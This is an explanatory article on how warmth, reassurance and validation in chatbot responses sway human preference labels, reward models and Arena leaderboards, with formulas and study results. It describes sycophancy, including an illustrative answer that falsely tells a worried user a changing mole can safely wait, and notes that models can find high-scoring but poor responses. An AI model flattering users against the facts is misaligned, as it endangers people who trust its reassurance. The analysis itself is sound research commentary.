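# How the emotional tone of AI responses affects human preference labels

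## What is a preference label, and how can tone enter it?

Companies that build chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude train them partly on human opinion. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the record of that choice is a preference label. Developers collect tens or hundreds of thousands of these labels to train new models. Public leaderboards rank models by the same kind of comparison.

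A response can be warm or curt, encouraging or flat, and the person choosing the better response takes in its tone and content together. If people tend to prefer warm responses regardless of what the responses claim, the labels will reflect that preference, and models trained on them may learn it. Researchers disagree about how strong the preference is when correctness is held constant, and the answer depends a good deal on how the labels were produced.

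### How people make a label

Every label needs a prompt, two responses, a rater and a choice. A rater is anyone who gives a preference label, paid or unpaid. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic, the company behind Claude, collected one widely used set of labels. Crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) wrote a message to a model, saw two responses, and chose the more helpful and honest one. The conversation then continued, so a single chat could yield several labels. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" meant.

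The workers could also mark how strongly they preferred their choice. The researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preference and counted all the others as wins of equal weight. A rater who found one response somewhat nicer therefore produces the same kind of label as a rater who found the other one dangerous. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this as the standard drawback of pairwise comparison, which may hide how strong a preference is.

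Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, collects labels from anyone who visits. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. A visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for one of them, declares a tie, or marks both as bad. The site gives no grading rubric, because its designers thought it would be too hard to get so many different people to follow one. The models' names appear only after the vote, which stops people from judging a model by its reputation, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out. Voters can still see the tone of each answer.

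Preference labels are also relative. Lambert (2025) warns in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen response is often not correct, only better than the alternative. The rater has to pick one even if both are wrong or both are right. When two responses are equally correct, the rater has to choose on some other basis, and tone is an obvious candidate.

### From labels to a trained model

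Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these choices to change a model's behaviour. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known recipe, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT. OpenAI first trained a language model to imitate responses that contractors had written. Contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to each prompt. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains thirty-six, so each ranking produced many labels.

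Those labels train a reward model. This is a language model whose usual output, the next word, gives way to a single number: a score for a given response to a given prompt. Nobody tells the reward model what the scores should be. It has only the record of which response won, and it needs some rule that links scores to wins. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952:

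$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two responses, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change them. The difference $r_A - r_B$ is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers A.

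Training adjusts the scores until the choices that raters actually made look probable. For each pair, the quantity to minimise is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The loss is about 0.13 when the reward model scores the chosen response two points above the rejected one, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 2.13 when it scores the rejected response two points higher. The loss is therefore largest when the model confidently disagrees with the rater, whether or not the rater was right.

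Neither formula contains a term for truth or tone. Both can enter only through the text of the responses and the choices people made between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters saw many pairs that differed only in warmth and picked the warmer response 60% of the time. The odds would be 1.5 to 1, and the reward model would fit those labels best by scoring the warmer responses about 0.4 points higher, whether or not the raters had good reasons for their choices.

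In the last stage the language model writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely in future. Ouyang and colleagues had it maximise

$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. The fraction compares how likely the model in training is to write that response with how likely the imitation-trained model was to write it. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting point, and $\beta$ sets its size. It is there because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model under enough pressure can find responses that score well without being good. The score also covers the whole response at once. If a kind sentence and a false sentence arrive together and the total is high, training makes both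 more likely.

Developers now do a good deal of training without this setup. According to Lambert, RLHF is now one part of a longer process, and developers increasingly reward verified answers directly for mathematics and other work that software can check. Some methods also skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs. Another language model, called an LLM judge, can replace the human rater. Preference labels keep most of their influence over qualities that no program can verify, especially style.

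Chiang and colleagues also use the Bradley-Terry formula to build the Arena leaderboard, with one score for each model instead of one for each response. A preference for warmth among voters could therefore affect a model's public ranking even if nobody trained on the votes.

### What counts as tone

The relevant features of a response are the affective ones, which express or address feeling: warmth, politeness, enthusiasm, empathy, praise and reassurance. Warmth means friendly, caring wording, regardless of what the response claims or recommends. Reassurance means telling a worried person that things are or will be all right.

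These features vary more independently than the everyday word "tone" suggests. Lambert illustrates style with two replies to someone panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt reply opens with "You'll be fine" and tells the person to practise and stop overthinking. The warmer one acknowledges the stress, calls it a normal reaction, and suggests a practice run and choosing one or two main points. Yet only the blunt reply offers flat reassurance. The warm reply is also twice as long and gives more specific advice, so a rater might prefer it for the advice and hardly notice the warmth.

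A writer who adds sympathy to a response usually adds words too, so researchers who want to study tone have to name it separately from unemotional properties such as length and formatting (headings, lists, bold type). Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) did this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* with 24 questions, which they had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, answer for pairs of responses from Anthropic's labels. One question was about which response is more empathetic, with an explanation that empathetic responses show an understanding of the person's emotional state. Others covered which is more polite, friendly or optimistic, without defining those words. Truthfulness, concision and clear structure each had their own question. No question covered reassurance, though the one on optimism came closest.

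Validation, which means telling users that their claim, choice or feeling is right or understandable, also needs separate treatment. Sharma and colleagues used two questions to measure agreement with the user's beliefs, separately from empathy and friendliness. Validation is often appropriate. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, note that a model should affirm a valid claim, respect a genuine preference and, where appropriate, acknowledge an experience. Validation becomes sycophancy when the facts or the situation do not warrant it. A response can also be friendly without agreeing with the user. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) uses responses rewritten to be more receptive, which are meant to reach the same substantive conclusions as the originals.

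Warmth also comes in degrees, and it can vary within a response. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) compares four sets of standing instructions that ask a model for increasing amounts of empathy. A further variant asks for warmth about emotional content and directness about factual content.

### A mole that has changed shape

To illustrate these distinctions, suppose someone tells a chatbot that a mole on their back has changed shape over the past two months and asks whether it can wait until a check-up in the spring.

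The comforting answer reads: "I'm so sorry you've had this on your mind. It's completely natural to worry, but moles often change a little as we get older, and this is nothing to be afraid of. It can safely wait until your check-up in spring, so please be kind to yourself until then."

The plain answer reads: "No, it should not wait. A change in a mole's shape can be a sign of melanoma, a skin cancer that is far easier to treat early. Many changed moles are harmless, but only an examination can show whether this one is. Book an appointment this week."

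The plain answer is correct, and the comforting one is dangerously wrong. They are about the same length and neither has any formatting, but they differ in several other ways. "I'm so sorry" expresses warmth. "Completely natural to worry" reasonably validates a feeling. "Nothing to be afraid of" is reassurance. The promise that the mole can safely wait is sycophantic because it matches what the user hopes rather than the medical facts.

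A corrected response could keep most of the kindness by opening with the same sympathy and then giving the plain answer's advice word for word. The reassurance would have to change, because "this is nothing to be afraid of" is a claim about the mole, and nobody in the conversation knows it to be true. Reassurance often contains unsupported claims like this, which politeness seldom does, so it is the affective feature hardest to separate from correctness.

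Suppose a rater chooses the comforting answer. Perhaps they believed it. Perhaps they couldn't tell which answer was right and chose the one that was more pleasant to read, or took its kindness as a sign of competence. Psychologists call that last pattern a halo effect, in which one favourable impression raises a person's ratings of unrelated qualities. The rater may also have thought that a frightened person needs calming first, which is a defensible view of helpfulness but a poor one here. Or they may have found the opening "No" rude.

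Choosing the plain answer is just as ambiguous. One rater may know that a changing mole needs a doctor. Another may know nothing about moles but reason that a needless appointment is less harmful than a missed cancer. A third may dislike sympathy from a machine, or prefer responses that get straight to the answer. This last rater would label this pair correctly, but might choose wrongly if the blunt response were the mistaken one.

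The reward model receives two texts and a label showing which one the rater preferred, but not the rater's reasons. A single label could reflect a taste for warmth, a medical misunderstanding or a misclick. It takes many labels, on pairs that differ in different ways, to begin to distinguish these causes.

### Who the raters are

Which of those reasons is likely depends on who is choosing. Visitors to a comparison site ask their own questions. By January 2024, Chiang and colleagues had gathered around 240,000 votes from about 90,000 such visitors, an average of fewer than three each. Visitors know better than anyone what they meant to ask and whether a response suits them, and they can test some responses by running the code or trying the recipe. But they are poorly placed to spot an error when they asked because they didn't know the answer. For example, a visitor who asks about a changing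 mole has a real fear that a response could soothe, and may have no medical knowledge.

Crowdworkers do this for pay. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that at one stage roughly 20 workers had supplied about 80% of the data. The researchers chose which workers to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. They told the workers that lying is not helpful, but did not expect them to check many facts, and found that they often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. A crowdworker can read a response and judge whether it is clear, polite and addresses the question, but looking up the medical facts about moles takes time.

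Some crowdworkers also judge responses to questions that somebody else asked. The roughly 40 contractors who worked for Ouyang and colleagues passed a screening test and received written instructions, but most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors had to infer what those customers wanted. Labelers who don't share the asker's worry may be less swayed by a comforting answer, but they may also be more willing to reward it because they won't be harmed if it is wrong. Lambert lists it as an open question whether the person who wrote the prompt should label the responses, since someone else might be less prone to reward sycophancy.

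The purpose of a labelling task can also affect which response people choose. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compare Arena's visitors and Anthropic's crowdworkers with the annotators of Community Alignment, a dataset collected from people in five countries to study differences in values. They suggest that an Arena visitor may just pick a personal favourite, while a Community Alignment annotator may think more explicitly about values.

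Domain experts can check claims in their own field that other labellers must take on trust. A dermatologist would immediately recognise the error in the comforting answer about the mole, but would be no better than a crowdworker at comparing two answers about tax law. Researchers also use the word "expert" loosely. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) used 58 "expert-level" labellers, mostly graduate students, and describes them as more skilled than average crowdworkers. That may well be true for many of the questions they saw, but a graduate student in engineering knows roughly as much about moles as a crowdworker does.

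## How can the effect of tone be separated from the effect of correctness?

Testing whether warm responses win more often than equally correct plain ones requires a measure of each response's warmth and a way to control for other differences. Some researchers use existing labels and adjust for those differences statistically. Others write new pairs of responses that differ only in tone and ask people to choose between them.

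### Putting a number on tone

The easiest method is to count words. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) does this for PRISM, a public dataset in which about 1,400 people rated responses from 21 models. It counts phrases of praise or validation from a fixed list and takes the logarithm of one plus the count, so a second compliment adds less than the first. Anyone can repeat the count and get the same answer, but the count ignores context. "Don't worry" scores the same in "don't worry, the mole can wait" and "don't worry about the cost, go this week", and sympathy that uses none of the listed phrases scores zero.

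Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, scored responses in the same dataset with Google's Perspective API, a trained classifier for online comments. It estimated the probability that each response showed compassion, respect and several other qualities. A classifier can detect sympathy that a word list would miss, but its users have to rely on its developers' definitions. Perspective's definition of respect covers both deference and acknowledging another person's validity, so a high respect score could reflect either politeness or validation.

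Researchers can write their own questions for an LLM judge. Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4's answers to score each pair of responses −1, 0 or +1, depending on which response had more of a given feature. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, compare responses on 40 traits, including friendliness, politeness, empathy and enthusiasm. For each trait, the judge picks one response, both or neither. The researchers argue that judging which of two responses is friendlier is often easier than scoring each one's friendliness consistently across a whole dataset.

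A judge reads the whole response, which is its main advantage over a word list but also a risk, because patient, thorough help can come across as caring even if it contains no kind words. If the judge marks good answers as warm, votes cast for quality will appear to be votes for warmth.

*HumT DumT* (2025) calculates how human-like a text is from the relative probabilities a language model gives it, without using word lists or judges. Human-like tone overlaps with warmth, but a rude reply can also sound very human.

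### Do the labels match what people see?

Findeis and colleagues checked their judge against two people, who labelled 101 pairs from Arena on ten traits without seeing the judge's answers. They measured agreement on whether a trait was relevant to the pair at all, and then, where both sides thought it was, agreement on which response had more of it. Random answers would score about 50% on either measure. These are some of the results for the judge they used in their main experiments:

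| Trait | Agreement on relevance | Agreement on which response |
|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 82% | 95% |
| More structured formatting | 81% | 89% |
| More polite | 74% | 87% |
| More factually correct | 82% | 64% |
| Average of all ten traits | 80% | 88% |

The judge does reasonably well on politeness and badly on correctness. The two people agreed on 90% of the correctness choices, so ambiguous pairs don't fully explain the judge's difficulty. Asking the judge several times and keeping only unanimous answers raised the correctness figure to 78%, but at three times the cost, so the researchers used single answers. The judge's weakness on correctness is a problem because separating tone from correctness requires good labels for both.

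Politeness was also the only affective feature among the ten, so the check did not test friendliness, empathy or enthusiasm. The two people, who both co-wrote the study, agreed on whether politeness was relevant in 78% of pairs, barely more than expected by chance given how often each of them used each label. Deciding whether tone matters in a pair seems to be harder than deciding which response has more of it.

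The choice of judge also matters, so a finding about politeness that rests on one judge deserves some suspicion. When Findeis and colleagues repeated some of their labelling with Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, the two judges gave opposite results on whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was more or less polite than GPT-4o. Both rated Gemini friendlier and more empathetic, however, and where both gave a statistically significant result, they agreed on its direction 95.5% of the time.

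Simple text measures can work less well. PRISM's participants had rated their chosen responses for qualities such as factuality, so Chen and colleagues could test whether their measures matched what people perceived. They used a count of numbers and capitalised words to measure factuality, but it had almost no association with perceived factuality once they controlled for the other features. Length had a stronger association. PRISM's participants did not rate warmth, so the list of validation phrases could not be tested in the same way.

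*Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for empathy. An LLM's empathy scores for 150 conversations had a rank correlation of 0.75 with a ranking built from people's choices between them, where 1 would mean identical order. The sample deliberately ranged from the worst conversations to the best, which makes agreement easier than among closely matched conversations. The correlation would also be about the same if both the people and the model were responding to general quality rather than empathy specifically.

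### Regressing the choice on the differences

Once every response has scores, the analyst subtracts B's scores from A's and fits a logistic regression, which estimates how well the differences predict the choice:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\left(\sum_k \beta_k \,(x_{A,k} - x_{B,k})\right)$$

$x_{A,k}$ is response A's score on feature $k$, such as warmth, truthfulness or length, and $\sigma$ is again the logistic function. The formula replaces each response's single score in the Bradley-Terry model with a weighted sum of feature scores. The coefficient $\beta_k$ is how much a one-unit lead on feature $k$ adds to the log odds of winning when the two responses score the same on the other features.

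Coefficients for features measured in different units, such as words and points of warmth, can't be compared directly. To make them comparable, *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023) rescales every feature to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before taking differences. A larger coefficient then means the feature matters more for predicting the choice.

Raising $e$ to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio. If two responses are evenly matched, the odds are 1 to 1. When one gains a one-unit lead on a feature with an odds ratio of 1.33, its odds become 1.33 to 1, and its chance of being preferred is 1.33 / 2.33, or about 57%. With an odds ratio of 1.12, the chance is 1.12 / 2.12, or about 53%. An odds ratio of 1.33 changes the chance less when a response is already strongly favored. A response with a 90% chance would go from odds of 9 to 1 to about 12 to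 1, which raises its chance to about 92%.

Odds ratios multiply, so with an odds ratio of 1.33 per unit, a two-unit lead gives 1.33 × 1.33, or about 1.77, which is a 64% chance of being preferred. Kyrychenko and colleagues report that a ten-point rise in the probability that a response shows reasoning and nuance increases its odds of getting the top score by 18%. Their coefficient is 1.036, which means that going from 0 to 1 raises the odds by 182%, and they divided that by ten. Compounding instead gives $e^{0.1036}$, a rise of about 11%. Dividing makes little difference when coefficients are small, but it overstates the effect when they are large.

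This method depends mainly on the other features being equal, and that condition can fail in several ways.

The most serious problem is a poor label for correctness, because controlling for correctness works only if the label is accurate. If the judge often misidentifies the more accurate response, many pairs that appear equally correct are not. The regression will then overstate the effect of warmth if warm responses also tend to be more accurate, and understate it if they tend to be less accurate.

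Correlated features cause another problem. A friendly response is usually polite and often empathetic, and to estimate separate effects, a regression needs pairs where, for example, one response is friendlier but not more polite or empathetic. Sharma and colleagues had this problem with two features for agreement with the user, one for views the user had stated and one for views the user had implied. The two effects were hard enough to separate that the researchers reported only the combined effect. A small coefficient on empathy might therefore mean that raters don't care about it, or that the regression attributed its effect to friendliness.

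Researchers can also control for too much. Expressing sympathy takes words, so an analysis that holds length constant tests whether raters like kind words that replace other words. Researchers who want to know what happens when a developer adds a sympathetic opening to every response need a comparison that lets length increase.

### The strength measure

Findeis and colleagues use a simpler calculation that handles one trait at a time. It begins with Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of how far two sets of labels agree beyond chance:

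$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad \text{relevance} = \frac{n_{\text{valid}}}{n_{\text{total}}}, \qquad \text{strength} = \kappa \times \text{relevance}$$

The two sets of labels are the raters' preferences and the judge's picks for the trait. $p_o$ is the share of pairs on which they agree, $p_e$ is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance, and relevance is the share of pairs in which the judge picked one response over the other.

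In an invented example of 1,000 response pairs, the judge finds one response friendlier in 360 pairs and no clear difference in the rest, so relevance is 0.36. Raters prefer the friendlier response in 234 of those 360 pairs, or 65%. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is (0.65 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.30. Strength is 0.30 × 0.36, or about 0.11. By comparison, the highest strength the researchers found in their Arena sample was 0.17, for structured formatting.

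Chance agreement is fixed at 0.50 because the judge sees the two responses in random order. Analysts more often estimate it from how often each labeller picks each position, but that estimate is wrong here if a dataset lists most of the winning responses second.

Strength runs from −1 to 1, and a value near zero can mean either that a preference is weak or that the responses rarely differ in the trait. In the Arena sample, the judge found a difference in offensiveness in only 70 of 10,000 pairs. Kappa for those pairs was 0.74, a very strong association, yet the strength was 0.005. The same could easily happen with reassurance. Most people asking about spreadsheets don't need comforting, so a dataset full of such questions would give reassurance a strength near zero even if frightened people chose it almost every time.

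The measure also doesn't adjust for other differences between responses. If friendlier responses are also longer and more accurate, the strength measured for friendliness includes raters' reactions to length and accuracy. Findeis and colleagues state that by "encouraged" they mean only that a trait correlates with the preferences.

### Same prompt, same model

Some confounding comes from the prompt. People who write about a bereavement probably receive warmer responses than people who ask for a recipe, and they may also be more generous raters. Preference labels avoid this problem because both responses answer the same message for the same person. Ratings on a scale don't, so Chen and colleagues built the comparison into their formula:

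$$\text{rating} = \alpha_{\text{conversation}} + \sum_k \beta_k x_k + \mu_{\text{model}} + \pi_{\text{position}} + \text{error}$$

The term $\alpha_{\text{conversation}}$ gives every conversation its own baseline. It accounts for whatever the competing responses share, including the prompt, the rater and the rater's mood, so the coefficients reflect only differences between responses to the same message. Separate terms account for each response's position on the screen and the model that wrote it.

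That last term deals with a problem that pairwise data share. Models have habits. If the best model on a site also happens to be the most cheerful, cheerful responses will win a lot of votes even if nobody cares about cheerfulness. Here is an invented set of 1,000 votes between a strong model that is usually warm and a weak model that is usually plain:

| Warmer response came from | Votes | Strong model won | Warmer response won |
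|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 800 | 560 (70%) | 560 (70%) |
| Weak model | 200 | 130 (65%) | 70 (35%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 690 (69%) | 630 (63%) |

The warmer response won 63% of the time (bottom right cell), which is odds of 1.70 to 1, but most of this apparent effect of warmth comes from the strong model winning. The strong model won 70% of its contests when it was the warmer one and 65% when it was not.

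To separate the two, the analyst adds a strength term for each model to the regression. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the version that Arena adopted:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\big(s_A - s_B + \gamma\,(z_A - z_B)\big)$$

$s_A$ and $s_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $z$ is the stylistic feature, and $\gamma$ is its effect after controlling for strength. The first version controlled for length and three kinds of formatting, but the same term works for warmth. In the invented data, the warmth difference is +1 when the strong model is warmer and −1 when the weak one is. The log odds of the strong model winning are 0.85 in the first row and 0.62 in the second. A strength gap of 0.73 and a warmth effect of 0.11 reproduce both, since 0.73 + 0.11 is about 0.85 and 0.73 − 0.11 is 0.62. The odds ratio for warmth is therefore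 $e^{0.11}$, or about 1.12. Between equally strong models, the warmer response would win 53% of the time instead of 63%.

Effects in real data can shrink in the same way. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a project at the research-recruitment company Prolific in which members of the public talk to two anonymous models and compare them. Prolific's later analysis of 49,383 HUMAINE votes, *The State of HUMAINE*, reports that a one-standard-deviation lead in sycophancy, as scored by an LLM judge, has a pooled odds ratio of 1.33 and a within-model odds ratio of 1.12. The log odds ratio falls from 0.285 to 0.113, a drop of about 60%.

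Prolific attributes the 60% drop in the estimate to weak, sycophantic models. This is puzzling, because sycophantic models that usually lose should lower the pooled estimate. The models with higher sycophancy scores would generally have to win, as they do in the table, for the estimate to shrink as it did. One possible explanation is that the judge scored some good responses as flattering, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm or rule this out.

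A within-model effect of warmth is still not a causal effect, because a model's warmer responses may also be its more complete ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with length. A response that explains its reasoning step by step is likely to be both longer and better, and their controls do not capture that. Adjusting for model strength can also remove part of the effect of warmth. If a model wins partly because it is consistently kind, its strength term will include the benefit of that kindness, and the estimated effect of warmth will reflect only how the model's tone varies between responses.

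Comparing two responses from the same model to the same prompt is a stricter control than adding model terms. PRISM has many such pairs, because after the first message participants rated two samples from one model. In these pairs, Chen and colleagues found that the effect of length fell from 5.56 rating points per standard deviation to 1.84. The comparison is imperfect because the pairs come from later in the conversations, but a drop that large suggests that model terms alone leave a good deal of confounding.

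### Changing the tone on purpose

Researchers can also prevent other differences between responses instead of adjusting for them. To make a counterfactual pair, they take one response and change only its tone, then ask people which version they prefer. If the facts, advice and length are the same, none of them can explain the choice.

Separating the two effects requires changing a response's tone while keeping everything else the same. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite responses, exaggerating one feature at a time, such as sycophancy or jargon. But a model also tidies the grammar and adds phrases it uses often, so people comparing the rewrite with the original might just choose the tidier text. The study therefore had the model rewrite the response a second time to remove the exaggerated feature, and compared the two rewrites.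 Because the model produced both, the side effects of rewriting should roughly cancel. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority choice was taken as the preference.

Rewriting twice does not help when adding the feature also changes the content. In one of Bharadwaj and colleagues' examples, the base response refers to research on the health benefits of exercise. The sycophantic version praises the user's insightful question, drops the reference to research, and claims that exercise aligns "perfectly" with good health. A rater who rejects it may dislike flattery, or may have noticed that it is less informative and overclaims. Someone has to read the pairs to check that the facts are the same, and ideally also ask a separate group whether the warm version seems warmer.

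Fully separating tone from correctness takes four versions of a response: warm and correct, plain and correct, warm and wrong, and plain and wrong. For the changing mole, both correct versions would say to book an appointment this week, but only the warm one would open with sympathy. Comparing those two shows how much warmth affects preference when the advice is right, and comparing the two wrong versions shows whether that effect is larger or smaller when the advice is wrong. Only comparing the warm, wrong version with the plain, correct one shows whether warmth can outweigh an error. This design works for sympathy but not for reassurance about the mole, because reassurance would contradict the correct advice.

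Counterfactual pairs also need large samples to detect small effects. With 100 pairs and no real preference, chance alone can easily produce a result between 40% and 60%. An effect as small as the 53% in the invented table would be indistinguishable from chance in that sample, although it could still matter across a hundred thousand training labels. And if a rewrite is much warmer than the responses raters usually see, they might reject it and still prefer the milder warmth of ordinary responses.

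## Do people comparing chatbots in open conversation prefer the warmer one?

On average they do, but only slightly, and the advantage seems to come more from enthusiasm and flattery than from politeness. The evidence comes from votes on Arena and in Prolific's HUMAINE project. Nobody deliberately varied tone in either, so the results are correlations, and some shrink considerably once analysts control for length or model strength.

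### Arena's sentiment control

In August 2024, Li and colleagues added length and formatting to Arena's ranking formula, but not tone. Newer chatbots on the site then seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones, and Arena's researchers wondered whether this was winning votes. They extended the formula to cover tone and published the results in April 2025, when the site was called LMArena, as *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

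The researchers used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, to give the chatbot's side of each conversation one of five tone labels: "very positive" (extremely enthusiastic or cheerful), "positive" (friendly and supportive), "neutral" (calm and factual), "negative" (slightly dismissive or critical) or "very negative" (angry, sarcastic or strongly dismissive). They instructed the model to ignore the user's messages and how happy or sad the subject was. They also counted emojis.

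This scale runs from hostile to cheerful, which is not quite the same as cold to warm. For example, "I'm so sorry you've had this on your mind" is warm but not cheerful, and a judge could reasonably label it positive or neutral. The scale has no separate labels for empathy, politeness or reassurance.

The researchers calculated how often responses with one label beat responses with another. Each figure below is the row's chance of beating the column:

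| | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 57% | 78% | 64% | 55% | – |
| Positive | 60% | 71% | 59% | – | 45% |
| Neutral | 46% | 64% | – | 41% | 36% |
| Negative | 35% | – | 36% | 29% | 22% |
| Very negative | – | 65% | 54% | 40% | 43% |

Cheerful responses do well, as expected, but very negative responses surprisingly beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena suggests that some users asked for negativity, with prompts such as "roast me", and then voted for the model that complied. An earlier sample of Arena votes fits this explanation. In the few pairs where the judge used by Findeis and colleagues found one response more offensive, voters chose it about 87% of the time.

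Another possible explanation is that voters prefer some blunt responses simply because they are correct. In the post's example of a very negative response, a user asks when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the model correctly replies that this never happened and that the question is nonsense.

The example of negative tone has the opposite problem. The user asks how many sisters Sally has if she has three brothers and each brother has two sisters. The correct answer is one. The response includes a complaint that the user needn't have mentioned that Sally is a girl, and then gives the answer as seven. Anyone who noticed the mistake would vote against this response whatever its tone. The neutral example also contains a mistake, since the user asked for a ten-word sentence and got nine words. LMArena chose these responses to illustrate tone, and they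 may not be typical, but they show how easily errors can affect a win rate for tone.

### How much survives the controls

The win rates also ignore length, formatting and which model wrote each response. The regression takes account of all three. LMArena ran it once with every feature, and again with only tone and emojis alongside the models' strengths:

| Feature | Coefficient, all features | Coefficient, tone and emojis only |
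|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.238 | – |
| Headers | 0.029 | – |
| Lists | 0.020 | – |
| Bold type | 0.014 | – |
| Very positive | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Emoji count | −0.004 | −0.005 |

Every response has exactly one tone label, so a label's coefficient can only be interpreted relative to another label's. Arena's description of neutral responses as "penalized" is therefore equivalent to saying that cheerful responses get a bonus. With all the controls, the gap between very positive and neutral is 0.054. Taken at face value, that is an odds ratio of about 1.06, or a 51% chance of beating an otherwise equal neutral response, compared with 64% in the raw win rates.

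The real advantage may be somewhat larger than 51%. LMArena does not explain how it scaled the tone labels, and if it standardised them, the coefficient for an uncommon label would be smaller than the effect of having that label. But standardising could hide an effect as large as the raw one only if the label were very rare.

Without length and formatting in the regression, the same gap is 0.088, so controlling for them removes almost 40% of it. Part of the apparent preference for cheerful responses was therefore a preference for long, well-formatted ones. Length has by far the largest coefficient, about eight times that of the very positive label. Emojis have a very small negative effect once the regression includes tone. LMArena publishes no margins of error for these numbers and acknowledges that cheerful responses may simply be better.

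With all the controls applied, Grok-3 (from xAI) and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 rose. Tone probably explains only part of these changes in rank, since Li and colleagues had seen earlier Claude models rise when they controlled for length and formatting alone.

LMArena promised to add sentiment control to every leaderboard category soon. It is unclear whether it did, and there is little sign that Arena applies the control today. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which accompanied a release of 140,000 conversations in July 2025, lists formatting and token counts, but not tone, as the data behind style control. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* doesn't mention sentiment control from late April to October 2026 either. Arena does still correct for other biases. In May 2026 it added terms to the formula for two biases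 it had found in a new source of votes, including a tendency to favour the model on the left.

### An earlier sample, where politeness earns nothing

Findeis and colleagues analysed 10,000 English-language Arena conversations from June to August 2024 and found much less sign of a taste for warmth. In the table below, strength combines the other two columns, and the win rates follow from the kappas they published:

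| The response that... | Pairs in which the judge saw a difference | Win rate in those pairs | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| has more structured formatting | 71% | 62% | 0.17 |
| is more verbose | 96% | 58% | 0.16 |
| is more factually correct | 30% | 68% | 0.11 |
| agrees more with the user | 11% | 66% | 0.04 |
| is more enthusiastic | 18% | 59% | 0.03 |
| compliments the user's question | 17% | 57% | 0.02 |
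| is more empathetic | 26% | 54% | 0.02 |
| is friendlier | 36% | 53% | 0.02 |
| is more polite | 42% | 51% | 0.01 |

Friendliness and empathy have small but statistically significant effects on which chatbot people prefer. Formatting and length have the largest effects, and politeness has no detectable effect. These estimates don't control for other factors, so the true effect of friendliness could be smaller, or larger if the friendly models were weaker in other ways.

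The teams measured different things, which explains most of the apparent conflict between this finding and the sentiment control results, where very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

Enthusiasm is the trait closest to Arena's scale. When the judge rated one response as more enthusiastic, that response won about 59% of the time, the same as the win rate of positive over neutral responses in the sentiment analysis. Enthusiasm has a strength of only 0.03 because the judge found a difference in fewer than a fifth of pairs. Politeness matches Arena's scale less closely, because Arena's judge would have labeled a calm, formal answer neutral even if it was extremely polite.

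The size of the difference in tone also matters. Comparing very positive responses with neutral ones means comparing excitement with plain fact, whereas Findeis and colleagues' judge could pick a response that was only slightly friendlier than the other. Some of the models had also become much more effusive between the summer of 2024 and April 2025.

Some people who voted against negative responses may have done so because the responses were unhelpful. In the 2024 sample, the more avoidant of two responses won only about 17% of the time, and a response that refused to answer won about 13% of the time against one that didn't. If Arena's judge labelled curt refusals as negative, cheerful responses would have beaten them easily.

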